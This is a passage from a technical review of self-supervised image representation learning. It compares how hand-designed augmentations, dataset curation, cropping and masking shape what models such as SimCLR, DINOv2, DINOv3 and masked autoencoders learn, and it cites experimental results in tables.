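| OpenImages | 74.0 | 59.3 | 58.4 | 46.6 | 52.3 | 75.9 |

Training on ImageNet worked best for tasks with one central object, and training on the scene collections worked best for scene tasks. When the networks were fine-tuned for tasks such as outlining objects and estimating depth, training on scenes had no consistent disadvantage.

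Van Gansbeke and colleagues also found that the standard crops almost always overlap, so the chair-and-table pair is uncommon. When they forced the crops of COCO pictures to overlap less, the training loss rose but performance on new tasks stayed stable. They attribute this stability to the camera angle, light and colours that even separate patches of one photograph share.

The two sets of results agree more closely than the two conclusions. In both, training on scenes lowers scores by a few points when the test is about single objects. Crops of a living room mostly have the room in common, which is label information for recognising rooms but much less useful for telling chairs from tables. Scene images therefore seem to change which classes the pairs give information about, rather than make the pairs useless.

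Van Gansbeke and colleagues made a version of ImageNet in which a few classes supply most of the pictures, and no score changed by more than half a point. The balance between ImageNet's classes is therefore not an important source of label information for this method.

### Which collection to train on

Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, trained SimCLR on a million images from each of four very different collections. They kept the settings Chen and colleagues chose for ImageNet, as most users do because tuning takes too much computation. The table gives linear-probe scores in per cent.

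| Trained on | Species (iNat21) | Objects (ImageNet) | Scenes (Places365) | Aerial images (GLC20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 49.3 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 70.7 |
| Objects | 37.3 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 71.6 |
| Scenes | 29.2 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 69.3 |
| Aerial images | 18.7 | 37.2 | 32.9 | 76.9 |
| All images, with labels | 79.1 | 74.1 | 53.9 | 82.6 |

With the same augmentations throughout, the best training images for each task came from the task's own collection. Choosing a collection therefore works like a very coarse label, because it determines which kinds of difference occur often enough to be worth representing.

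Mixing image collections didn't improve accuracy. A model trained on 250,000 ImageNet images reached 60.8% on the ImageNet probe. Adding 250,000 scene images lowered this to 59.6%, while adding 250,000 more ImageNet images raised it to 62.9%. Cole and colleagues suggest that varied images are easier to tell apart, which makes the contrastive task too easy for the model to learn much.

SimCLR trails supervised training by 30 points on species but only 4 on scenes. On iNat21, it nearly matches a supervised network at telling kingdoms apart and falls further behind as the groups get narrower. Colour distortion could explain this if species differ in colour. Cole and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because the same pattern appears on ImageNet, for which the augmentations were tuned. They suspect that the contrastive loss favours large visible differences over subtle ones,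 but they did not test this by varying the augmentations. Xiao and colleagues raised accuracy on iNaturalist species by giving colour and rotation separate embedding spaces, so the augmentations are probably responsible for some of the gap.

### How DINOv2's training set inherits human categories

These collections are small by current standards, and the largest collections are no longer simply gathered from the web. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue in *DINOv2* that self-supervised methods can produce general-purpose features if they train on enough curated data from diverse sources. They built an automatic pipeline to assemble such a dataset, LVD-142M, which contains 142 million images.

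*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The pipeline starts from a few million "seed" images in curated collections such as ImageNet-22k, a larger ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, and Google Landmarks. It also takes in a pool of 1.2 billion uncurated web images.
2. A network that has already trained on ImageNet-22k without labels turns every image into a vector.
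3. The pipeline compares the vectors by cosine similarity, and uses clustering and nearest neighbours to find the web images that most resemble the seeds.
4. It balances the different concepts and adds the selected images to the seeds.

For example, given a seed photograph of a lighthouse, the pipeline adds web photographs whose vectors are close to the seed's. It leaves out a blurry picture of a car park that resembles no seed. It never reads a label or caption.

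People created the seed collections by choosing a list of categories and gathering pictures to match. Retrieval then selects unlabelled images that resemble the seeds, so the choice of categories affects which images are used for training. The similarity measure also depends on that choice, because the network that computes the image vectors was trained on one of the seed collections. This kind of label information shows only that a photograph probably belongs to one of the chosen categories, not which one. Researchers removed the hand-designed augmentations from DINOv2 in 2024, but this source of label information remained.

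As evidence that such selection matters, Lao presents a plot of ImageNet linear-probe accuracy against the number of training images for models from the DINO family. Accuracy rises as object-centric data grows and drops when the data becomes more generic. Lao concludes that the training objective keeps enforcing invariances that no longer hold for the more generic images.

The figure is not a controlled comparison. It uses models from two papers, published in 2021 and 2023, and Lao does not describe keeping the network, training recipe and training length the same while changing only the images. Testing on ImageNet also favours models trained on object-centric images, as Van Gansbeke and colleagues found. On a test with scenes, the drop could be smaller or even become a gain. Cole and colleagues' mixing experiment is better evidence for the same claim because it fixed the method and varied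 the images, but it used SimCLR and at most a million images.

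## Are hand-designed augmentations still needed with very large datasets?

DINOv2's 142 million training images already carry some label information, because the people who built the collection decided which kinds of picture to include. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) tested how much hand-designed augmentations add to that by training DINOv2 with fewer and fewer of them, and lost very little accuracy. This result is the strongest challenge to the idea that augmentations supply the supervision. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) repeats the usual account, that augmentations make a network ignore "style" and keep the content of an image.

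DINOv2 combines DINO's matching of views with iBOT's masking, in which the student predicts the teacher's features for masked patches. The standard recipe takes two large crops and eight small ones from each image. It then randomly flips, blurs and recolours the crops, turns some grey, and *solarises* some (inverts their brightest pixels).

### DINOv2 with fewer and fewer augmentations

Moutakanni and colleagues compared four settings. All of them keep the masked patches.

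| Setting | How the program makes the views | ImageNet accuracy after training on 142 million images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Crops of random size, enlarged or shrunk to a fixed size, each with its own colour changes | 84.4 |
| Shared | The same kind of crops, but all views of an image get the same colour changes | 84.0 |
| Crop + Resize | Crops of random size, resized, with no colour changes | 83.5 |
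| Crop | Crops without resizing | 83.4 |

Random colour changes normally give the network more varied images and also train it to ignore colour. The Shared setting keeps the first effect without the second. In the Original setting, one view of a lemon might be tinted green and the other grey, so the network has to match them by something other than colour. In the Shared setting both views are green, so the network still sees a green lemon, which the collection may not contain, but nothing in the pair trains it to ignore colour.

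The example of the eight circles and squares shows the same difference. Suppose the collection contains only the four red images. Independent recolouring creates the four blue ones and pairs each with its red counterpart, which rules out every labelling by colour. Shared recolouring also creates the blue images, but it pairs red with red and blue with blue, so a labelling by colour remains possible even though the network trains on twice as many images.

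The gap between Original and Shared therefore measures the benefit of enforcing invariance to colour. It was 1.3 points with training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, 1.0 on ImageNet-22k's roughly 14 million, and 0.4 on LVD-142M's 142 million. On LVD-142M, the score fell by 1.0 point from Original to Crop. Losing the invariance accounted for 0.4 of this, losing the extra variety for 0.5, and losing the resizing for 0.1.

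Moutakanni and colleagues measured how similar each network's representations of an image and its altered copies were. As expected, networks trained without independent colour changes were less invariant, but they classified ImageNet photographs almost as well as networks trained with them. Results on street signs, logos and medical images were mixed. Keeping colour information did not consistently help on signs and logos, even though colour often identifies the class there.

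The result also depends on careful training. With unsuitable hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), accuracy dropped by 29 points, which on its own would suggest that DINOv2 needs its augmentations. According to Moutakanni and colleagues, training with crops and masks alone requires more varied data, a longer schedule and more careful optimisation, all of which take computing time. They argue that limited computing power can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about which parts of a method are necessary.

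### Do augmentations mainly enlarge the dataset?

Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by making the dataset larger and more varied, and that invariance matters much less. If so, augmentations should help less as the number of real images grows. Geiping and colleagues found this in supervised training, where the benefit of the strongest combination of alterations shrank fastest as they added real images. The augmentation graph is another reason to expect this, because more photographs add links between views, so crops alone can connect a class that would otherwise need stronger alterations.

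The evidence for the conclusion is good but narrower than it first seems. On the largest collection, variety accounts for 0.5 of the 1.0 points and invariance for 0.4, which is close to an even split, though both amounts are small. The comparison with SimCLR also mixes the effects of method and dataset size. Grill and colleagues report that removing colour distortion on ImageNet lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 22.2 points but BYOL's by only 9.1, so part of SimCLR's dependence on it comes from the method rather than the small dataset.

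The three collections also differ in more than size, since LVD-142M was selected automatically. The gap might have closed more slowly on 142 million random web images. No run in this comparison separates the effect of dataset size from that of selection.

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of image selection alone. DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.1 billion in its predecessor, DINOv2. Its training images come from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram images. The team trained the same model on a shortened schedule using the raw pool, two automatically curated selections and the final mixture.

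| Training images | ImageNet, linear probe (%) | Objects from odd angles (ObjectNet) | Species (iNaturalist 2021) | Finding the same Paris landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced by clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Similar to chosen seed collections | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Final mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Curation raised scores by 2.4 points on ImageNet and about 17 points on species classification. Removing every augmentation except cropping from DINOv2 lowered its ImageNet score by 1.0 point. The two experiments used different models and schedules, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that at this scale the choice of images matters more than the choice of colour changes.

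Curation also brings label information back in. Siméoni and colleagues chose the seed collections to cover visual concepts relevant to later tasks, and one training batch in ten consists entirely of photographs from ImageNet, the collection on which they test the model. The clustering relied on DINOv2 to turn each picture into a vector. If DINOv2's own augmentations affected which pictures counted as similar, they would influence even a network trained on these images without any colour changes.

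Applying the same alteration to both views also does not always preserve the information it affects, as Xiao and colleagues found when they rotated both views of a photograph by the same angle.

### What crops still assume

The Crop setting drops the colour changes but still pairs two parts of one picture. This pairing relies on a human decision that the parts belong together, which works as long as most pictures show one main thing. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski, 2026) tested how much of DINO's training signal comes from this pairing by training a large vision transformer on ImageNet for 100 epochs and changing what the network had to match.

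Each network received three scores. The first is nearest-neighbour accuracy, where each photograph is classified by a vote among the most similar labelled photographs, with no further training. The second is the usual linear probe. The third tests the features of individual patches. Given a point in one picture, such as a cat's left ear, the program finds the most similar patch in a picture of another cat, and the score is the share of points matched close to the right place.

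| What the network matches | Nearest neighbours (%) | Linear probe (%) | Matching points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large crops of one image | 72.4 | 72.6 | 31.2 |
| Four recoloured copies of a single crop | 22.4 | 38.5 | 20.1 |
| One large crop and eight small ones | 47.0 | 57.0 | 10.6 |
| Crops from two different images of the same class | 31.0 | 38.3 | 7.3 |
| Nothing, with only the masked-patch task | 1.8 | 9.4 | 6.8 |

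The second row is the reverse of the Shared setting. Moutakanni and colleagues shared the colour changes and let the crops differ, which lowered the ImageNet score by 1.3 points. Sunagad and colleagues shared the crop and let the colours differ, which lowered the nearest-neighbour score by 50 points and the linear-probe score by 34. The two studies used different recipes and measures, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. Most of the performance of this family of methods comes from matching different parts of one image.

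The experiment doesn't show that crops are enough by themselves, because Sunagad and colleagues kept the colour changes on in all the crop experiments. They regard colour changes as necessary for training at this scale. They stayed with ImageNet because running more than 20 configurations on DINOv2's full data would have taken too much compute.

The result in the fourth row is surprising, because two photographs of the same class are a correctly labelled pair by definition. Such pairs carry more label information than any augmentation, and supervised training uses the same information very successfully. Sunagad and colleagues conclude that similarity between members of a class cannot replace the alignment of two views of one object. That may hold for the DINO loss with these settings. But they kept the learning rate of the standard runs, and the 29-point drop in Moutakanni's study is a reason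 not to read too much into a failure with settings tuned for something else.

The best crop size still depends on the task. In another set of runs, both crops always covered the same share of the image. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was best when that share was 40%. The best share was 60% for matching points between different objects of one kind, and 72% for matching points on the same object seen from two sides. Depth estimation, tracking and outlining objects also favoured large crops. Tuning the crop size on ImageNet classification therefore gives crops that are too small for those tasks.

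Moutakanni and colleagues suggest that cropping without resizing, along with masking, may be among the few augmentations that apply to almost any kind of data. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) applied cropping to text, training models contrastively on pairs of passages cut from the same document. A transformer that started from random weights came within 2.6 points, on average, of one that started from a pretrained model, in nearest-neighbour accuracy on the collection it trained on. This method assumes that two passages from one document share a topic, which is usually true of a scientific abstract but less often true of a newspaper page. Bendidi and colleagues found that cropping an image of cells can remove the part that matters.

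### What a mask assumes

Masked image modelling also does without pairs of augmented views. MAE works with little or no augmentation, and its training does not push it to become invariant to colour, because it has to reproduce colour. I-JEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture that Assran and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts features instead of pixels. According to Siméoni and colleagues, this change produces features that are more powerful and less tied to fine detail.

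A mask still imposes a prior on what the network learns. The network lowers its loss by using whatever the visible part of an image reveals about the hidden part. A feature that is entirely visible may not help with this prediction, and the network has no basis for inferring one that is entirely hidden. Training therefore mainly teaches the network patterns that are partly visible and partly hidden, and whoever chooses the mask's size and shape decides which patterns those are.

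Hiding large blocks of a picture, rather than scattered patches, makes small things matter less in training and large things matter more. For example, a picture might be divided into a grid of 4 by 4 patches, with a small bird covering two neighbouring patches. If the program hides eight of the 16 patches at random, the chance that it hides exactly one of the bird's two patches is 2 × (8/16) × (8/15), or 53%. If it instead hides the left or right half of the picture, the chance falls to 17%, because only four of the grid's 24 pairs of neighbouring patches cross the middle line. A stretch of sea that fills the whole picture is partly hidden and partly visible either way.

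This prior concerns only the scale of the patterns, not whether red and blue circles belong together. In the eight-image example, all 256 labellings would remain possible under any mask. Masked methods therefore don't need a designer's judgement about colour, but they also lose its benefit when it is right. This may be why their representations often need fine-tuning before they classify well.

### When predicting features beats reconstructing pixels

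In *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues worked out mathematically what augmentations must do in each kind of method. They studied linear networks, for which the best solution has an exact formula. In their model, an image has components that a later task needs, such as the object, and irrelevant ones, such as the background. Supervised, reconstruction and joint-embedding networks all train on the same altered images.

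With unlimited images, their formulas come down to a score for each component. Let v be the component's variance, which measures how much it varies from image to image, and let a be the variance that the augmentation adds to it. Then

$$\text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v + a} \qquad\qquad \text{reconstruction: } \frac{v^2}{v + a}$$

An encoder with k outputs keeps the k components with the highest scores. The joint-embedding score is the share of a component's variation that survives the augmentation, so a component that the augmentation does not change scores 1, however faint it is. The reconstruction score is that share multiplied by v, so reconstruction favours components that account for many of the pixels.

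For example, suppose the encoder has one output, the object has a variance of 1, and the augmentation adds 0.5 to that variance. The object's score is 1/1.5 = 0.67 under both methods. The table shows whether the background scores higher.

| Background | Joint-embedding score | It keeps | Reconstruction score | It keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (variance 4), not altered | 1.00 | Background | 4.00 | Background |
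| Strong, augmentation adds 4 | 0.50 | Object | 2.00 | Background |
| Strong, augmentation adds 24 | 0.14 | Object | 0.57 | Object |
| Faint (variance 0.25), not altered | 1.00 | Background | 0.25 | Object |

When the background is strong, the joint-embedding method needs only a moderate alteration of the background to discard it, while reconstruction needs one several times larger than the background's natural variation. When the background is faint, reconstruction keeps the object without help from the augmentation, but the joint-embedding method fails unless the augmentation alters the background. With one useful component, joint embedding needs less help from the augmentation than reconstruction does if the irrelevant part varies more than the useful part, and the reverse is true if it varies less.

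The number of training images does not appear in either score. Van Assel and colleagues proved that a supervised network overcomes badly chosen augmentations once it has enough images, because it sees the same label with many different backgrounds. A self-supervised network does not, so if its augmentations vary the irrelevant components too little, it keeps the wrong component however much data it gets.

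They checked the comparison on deep networks by testing linear probes on photographs corrupted with pixelation, random noise or zoom blur. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% of its starting value for MAE, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. The three methods differ in more than their prediction target, and BYOL used a ResNet while the others used vision transformers, so the test supports the theory but doesn't isolate the cause. They recommend reconstruction when the irrelevant features are weak and nobody knows which augmentations work, and joint embedding otherwise.

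The theorem need not conflict with Moutakanni and colleagues' finding that more data made up for missing augmentations. One reason is that their Crop setting still has an augmentation that varies the irrelevant parts of the image. Two crops of a dog on a lawn show different patches of the lawn, and often the same dog. In the formula, this adds more variance to the background than to the object, which is what a joint-embedding method needs. The theorem also assumes that the encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are useful components, so anything irrelevant takes the place of something useful. A large vision transformer outputs 1,024 numbers, so it can represent colour alongside shape, and a linear probe can ignore the colour if the task doesn't need it. The theorem does not cover that case, and the DINOv2 experiments cannot show how well the network would do with a small representation.

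### Adding augmentations back to masked autoencoders

If masked autoencoders lack something that augmented pairs provide, adding such pairs should improve them. Fuller, Lowe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked Swingers* with a small change to MAE. Besides image patches, a vision transformer processes an extra vector, the *CLS token*, which can summarise the whole image. MAE's decoder receives the visible patches and the CLS token and fills in the hidden patches.

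The new method makes two views of each image with separate augmentations and masks. It encodes both, swaps their CLS tokens and then decodes each view as usual. Suppose view 1 shows a dog's head with a green tint and view 2 shows the dog's body in grey. The decoder fills in the hidden patches of view 1 using that view's visible patches and view 2's CLS token, which summarises view 2. The dog's breed helps with this and the grey colouring doesn't, so the encoder learns to summarise what the two views share. The loss is still MAE's squared error on pixels. The method uses no negatives or teacher, and collapse is not a danger because the target is the image itself.

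"Full-Swingers" swaps the tokens for every image. "Half-Swingers" uses one view's token to decode both views, so half of the time a token helps rebuild its own view. The comparison with MAE is unusually careful. Fuller and colleagues trained 27 networks with each of the three methods, covering three training lengths, three strengths of augmentation and three kinds of mask, and gave MAE two views per image so that it used the same amount of computation. The table gives results, in per cent, after 800 epochs on ImageNet. Omniglot tests recognition of handwritten characters from a single example.

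| Test | MAE | Half-Swingers | Full-Swingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | 65.0 | 63.9 | 54.2 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| Omniglot, frozen features | 48 | 77 | 83 |

On ImageNet, Half-Swingers beat the tuned MAE by 4.2 points in nearest-neighbour accuracy, but it scored slightly lower on the linear probe, and fine-tuning erased the difference. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points, averaged over ten tests with frozen features, is measured against the network that MAE's original developers released. The 4.2-point gain is between the best recipes for each method, which the team chose by their results on the ten labelled tests. Averaged over all nine combinations of augmentation and mask, the gain at 800 epochs was 0.5 points. Augmentation clearly helps a masked autoencoder produce a useful summary, but how much it helps depends on finding the right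 strength, which the team did using labels.

In the most informative test, both views had the same augmentation and differed only in their masks. Nearest-neighbour accuracy from the CLS token fell from 50.3% to 12.1% for Half-Swingers and from 39.2% to 11.7% for Full-Swingers. These drops are far larger than the 0.4 to 1.3 points DINOv2 lost when its views shared colour changes, probably because the views in this test also share their crop, while those in the Shared setting do not. This fits Sunagad and colleagues' finding that a network learned little from matching recoloured copies of a single crop. Even so, among the networks trained for 200 epochs, Full-Swingers with shared augmentation had the highest accuracy after fine-tuning, 82.0%. A summary that keeps the details of one particular view seems to be less useful without further training but a better starting point for it.

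The difference between views also determines how long further training keeps helping. With weak augmentation and ordinary masks, Full-Swingers got worse at nearest-neighbour classification with longer training. With strong augmentation and masks that hide large continuous areas, its accuracy rose from 30.4% after 100 epochs to 37.1% after 200 and 41.2% after 800. This matches the sweet spot described by Tian and colleagues, even though Full-Swingers never compares two representations directly.

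In a final experiment, Fuller and colleagues trained for 50 more epochs after the first 800, swapping tokens between each image and its nearest neighbour in the training set and using only crops and flips as augmentations. Nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 56.1% to 61.3% on ImageNet and from 15.1% to 21.2% on species. The Omniglot score fell from 77.3% to 70.0%, and the score for recognising individual animals fell slightly. Pairing two similar photographs trains the network to treat them as belonging together, which helps when the classes are broad but hurts when the task is to tell similar things apart. The neighbours were chosen using the network's own representation, so people's choice of augmentations for the first 800 epochs also influenced these pairs.

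### What large models use in 2025 and 2026

DINOv3 keeps the crops and the masks. It takes two large crops of 256 by 256 pixels and eight small ones of 112 by 112 from each image. Half of the large crops also have between 10% and 50% of their patches masked, and the student network has to predict the features of those patches. The report leaves the other settings to its released configuration files.

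The public DINOv3 recipe for training on ImageNet still uses all the usual augmentations. *Growing to See* (2026), which follows that recipe, lists colour jitter, conversion to grey, blur, solarisation and horizontal flips. Keeping independent colour changes is sensible there, because Moutakanni and colleagues found that they helped most on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images. But we can't infer from this recipe what the 6.7-billion-parameter model would lose without them.

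Signs and logos, where the results without augmentations were mixed, remain a weak point for these models. On a collection of German traffic signs, DINOv2 scores 78.2%, DINOv3 87.5% and PE-core, a model trained on images with captions, 94.8%. On one collection of logos, the scores are 52.9%, 86.0% and 93.2%. Siméoni and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the lack of text in training, since a network trained without captions has a harder time connecting the shapes of letters with anything. They also cite earlier work suggesting that the choice of training images matters for such tasks. The 33-point gain on logos from DINOv2 to DINOv3 is consistent with an effect of image choice, although DINOv3 is also a much larger model.

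A larger model does not make up for uncurated data. Web-DINO, which uses the DINOv2 method to train a 7-billion-parameter network on uncurated data, averages 90.2% on 12 smaller classification datasets. DINOv2 averages 92.6% with less than a sixth of the parameters, and DINOv3 averages 93.0%.

Image collections outside ordinary photography are smaller, and designers still choose augmentations for them by hand. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) pretrains DINO on microscope images with crops, mirroring, brightness and contrast changes, and occasional blur and solarisation. When the team fine-tuned the network to outline cells, stronger augmentations lowered its scores, so they kept only slight brightness changes and image inversion. They left out geometric augmentations at that stage because the training target contains directions, which they would have had to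 recalculate for every rotated or flipped image.

Three-dimensional medical scans have no colour to alter, so *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (2025) adapts DINOv2 to them by replacing colour changes with alterations that imitate differences between scanners and hospitals: random contrast, added noise, shifts in the distribution of brightness, and *Gibbs noise*, the faint ripples that appear near sharp edges in MRI scans. A knee scan may have only about 30 slices, so a crop with equal sides in all three directions makes little sense. The method instead crops within each slice as it would crop a photograph, and chooses separately how many slices to keep.
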